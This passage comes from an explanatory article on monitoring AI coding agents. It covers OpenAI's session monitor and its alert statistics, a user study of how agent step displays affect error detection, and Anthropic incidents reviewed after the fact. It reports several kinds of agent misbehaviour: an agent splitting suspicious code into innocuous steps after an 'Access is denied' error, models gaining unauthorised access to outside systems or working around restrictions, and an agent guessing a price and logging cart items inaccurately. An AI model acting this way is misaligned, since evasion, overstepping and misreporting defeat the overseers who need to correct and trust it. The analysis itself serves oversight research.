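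The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That fits the experiment if such changes are rare enough for the user to stop and think, though it didn't test people under those conditions.

### OpenAI's severity levels

People who approve commands one at a time can also miss a problem that is spread across several commands. In a case at OpenAI, an agent that got an "Access is denied" error tried to get around it by splitting a suspicious piece of code into small steps, so that no single step looked like a problem. A person who saw each step separately might have approved them all, whereas OpenAI's monitor read the whole session.

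OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents is built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026), it examines each session, including the agent's written reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It assigns suspicious cases a category and a severity level and alerts people, who investigate. The severity level measures how serious the behaviour is, not how likely it is that the monitor has read the session correctly.

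Over five months and tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts. Many came from OpenAI staff testing the system with attacks. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which covers rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about seven a day. Anthropic's rate of manual review is similar, at about 50 records a week, according to ai.rud.is. A small team could examine every case at that rate, so the order of the queue would matter much less than in the example with 1,018 alarms and time for 100. The most important decisions come earlier, when software chooses which sessions people see. But OpenAI's count covers only moderate alerts, and there could be many more minor ones.

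The zero at the top level could mean that nothing so serious happened. It could also mean that the monitor missed such sessions or rated them too low. Suppose that *N* of them occurred and that the monitor recognised each one independently with probability *h*. The chance that it recognised none is

(1 − *h*)^*N*.

If *h* were 50%, a count of zero would be surprising (a chance below 5%) with five or more such sessions. If *h* were 10%, zero would be unsurprising with up to 28 such sessions, and if it were 1%, with almost 300. These figures assume that misses are independent, which is unlikely because an agent that had found a way to deceive the monitor once could do it again. In that case, the tens of millions of sessions would provide little evidence about that kind of misconduct.

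OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but the company considers that test easier than real use in several respects. IT Brief UK also reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored (0.1% of 20 million sessions would be 20,000). This traffic came mainly from unusual or local set-ups, so it may differ from the rest.

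OpenAI has since expanded the system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers before the human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. More layers can spare people many false alarms, but each can also discard real problems. If a case had to pass all four layers, and each independently missed 5% of the real problems that reached it, people would never see about 19% of them.

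OpenAI now evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. The audits can reveal missed cases if they include sessions that the monitor classified as harmless. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, adds six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. These are selected cases, so comparing them with the 1,000 moderate alerts can't show whether agents are behaving better or worse.

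### How the display of an agent's steps affects error finding

An overseer who opens a session after an alert has to find out what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, reports three studies of how the display of an agent's steps affects this task. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who used or reviewed a web-browsing agent.

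In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the agent's usual display, which lists every step along with summaries and screenshots. They found it long and tiring to read, and they missed small errors. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, the log recorded three items in a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed the log.

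The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. They spent about 525 seconds per task with the checklist, compared with 390 with the others. Each kind of summary was used for different tasks, so some of these differences may reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

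Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An overseer could make the same mistake with a monitor's summary of a session. A sensible sequence of steps can include a step that the agent did badly or shouldn't have taken.

For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with this display and four with the original one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

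| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per judgement | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the participant recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when the participant accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display's advantage came entirely from participants accepting two more correct answers than they had with the original. An overseer looking for misconduct would therefore make fewer false accusations with the new display but miss just as many cases.

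Participants recognised wrong answers about 41 seconds faster with the new display. Across all judgements, they were only 12 seconds faster per case, which would save about 20 minutes over 100 cases. With 12 participants, the study was too small to distinguish either difference from chance.

The rise in false confidence may matter more, because a confident overseer has less reason to ask for a second opinion. The checklist marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and the researchers suspect that rows of green ticks reassured people. They had prepared the marks by hand from the agent's account, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met got a tick. In effect, the checklist gave participants a verdict on each requirement without checking the agent's account. Showing only the evidence, as in the fact-checking experiments, would avoid the ticks but give the overseer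 more to read.

None of the studies included a monitor's report, so they are better evidence of what overseers miss after opening a case than of which report format would lead them to the right case. Also, half of the answers in the studies were wrong, a far higher share than in a monitoring queue.

### Incidents that surfaced late

In the most serious failures at Anthropic, nobody examined the sessions in time. In July 2026, the company scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these records in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and identified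 a fourth incident, from January.

That incident went undiscovered for about seven months. A probability or a better ranking could not have helped, because the records never reached the scan that would have scored them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, in which models exploited a basic software flaw, worked around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company believes the cases it has identified so far had minimal impact.

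Outsiders can't easily judge from published figures how well Anthropic's monitoring works. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of the company's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the company's report, so they couldn't test how reviewers handled individual alerts.

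Even a prompt alert may come too late for an action that takes effect at once. If a model wrongly submits a form on a real website, a monitor that examines the session half an hour after it ends can alert Anthropic but can't stop the submission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company has added for its tests. The classifier looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape the test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a human.

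A false alarm there does little more than interrupt a test, so the company can set a low threshold. The person who receives the alert no longer has to decide whether to stop the agent, but has to check whether other sessions have the same problem. All four incidents involving unauthorised access happened in tests from one outside partner, where a faulty set-up had left the models connected to the internet. An alert about any one of them could have led a reviewer to the others if it had named the test and the partner that supplied it.
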